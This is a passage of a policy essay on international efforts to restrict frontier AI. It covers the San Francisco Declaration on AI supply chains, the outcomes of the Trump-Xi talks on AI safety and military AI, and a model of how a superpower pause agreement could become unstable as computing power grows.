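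A middle power that shuts out American firms could turn to China, but China has not accepted the ban either. Hsiao reports that at a summit in New Delhi on the same September weekend, Chinese President Xi Jinping promoted a China-led network of open-source AI for developing economies.

Some of the states with the most leverage have since moved closer to Washington. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Taiwan was not among these first signatories. According to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), an American official expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, which would bring in the home countries of Zeiss and ASML.

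The text, reprinted in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mentions neither a ban nor frontier safety testing. Its signatories affirm that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and they want coordinated efforts against "economic coercion, supply chain disruptions" and unfair trade practices. They also plan working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. The signatories accept no specific duties, so the text does not legally prevent South Korea from withholding memory chips from an American developer. Doing so would be politically difficult, however, because a chip embargo on an American firm is the kind of disruption they have promised to resist together.

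India, Japan and South Korea are on LaForge and Orr's list of middle powers, and all three have signed the declaration. They could still cooperate on testing, and the declaration might even help them argue for it, since it defines sensitive technologies to include those whose misuse could endanger national security. But signing does not guarantee benefits. Singapore signed on a Sunday, and the next day Washington announced that chip shipments to Singapore would need licences.

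China is not part of the arrangement. Its foreign ministry responded that countries should not form closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA (2026). When Washington announced its rule on overseas data centres the day after the signing, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures.

### What the US–China talks produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the September meeting they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Officials also discussed an emergency mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents. VOA, citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that it was not yet operating and that communication relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. American officials also wanted to exchange methods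 for testing advanced systems.

After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called more generally for AI always to remain under human control.

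This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, which covered only one kind of decision. But it concerns how armies use AI, so a laboratory in either country could comply and still train any model it liked. Its scope would also depend on what counts as a major operation, since a drone that picks its own target in a skirmish might not qualify.

The two governments remain divided over chips. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier model, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they developed their own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that earlier meetings extended a trade truce only until 10 January 2027. Analysts quoted in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* thought the American side had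 made few concrete gains. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

### If the home states joined

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges the usual objection to the United States adopting a ban before China does, which is that China would overtake it. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American laboratories closely. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and use data sets developed for others. If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. The analysis concludes that limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. But it considers a slowdown and delayed releases, so it gives less support to a permanent ban, under which any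 lead would eventually run out.

American politics could change the government's position. In the November 2026 elections, 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Krueger, who founded a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reads the results as a demand for a pause in AI development itself. He quotes a Democratic member of Congress who wants a pause to be her party's first priority. But people can vote against a data centre because of electricity prices, so polls that ask directly about a pause are better evidence for his view.

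If both home states joined, a ban could reach the places where most frontier models are built. The two governments could license laboratories, inspect data centres and imprison managers, and a developer could no longer comply by geofencing. A firm that moved to a third country would need chips that the coalition controlled. The MIRI team's argument about partial membership would be much stronger, because the remaining outsiders would have few chips and good reasons to join.

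The two governments would still have to trust the arrangement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which they agree in 2029 to avoid a race and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. In its model, the agreement holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. That time shrinks during the pause, even if both sides comply, because computing power keeps growing.

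Suppose a secret project would at first need 12 months to gain a decisive lead, and the other side would need five months to discover it and catch up. If the computing power available to a cheat doubles each year, a project started after one year would need six months, and one started after two years would need three. The agreement would therefore become unsafe during the second year, even if nobody had cheated. Each government might leave early because it expected the other to. The hardwired pause would remove much of this problem by stopping growth in training-capable chips, but not the part that comes from better algorithms.

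Middle powers would have a more useful role under an agreement between the superpowers than they have now. If one side broke it, the Netherlands and Germany could refuse to supply that side with machines and parts, and the other superpower would support them. At present, an embargo on a frontier developer would put them in conflict with its home state without that support.
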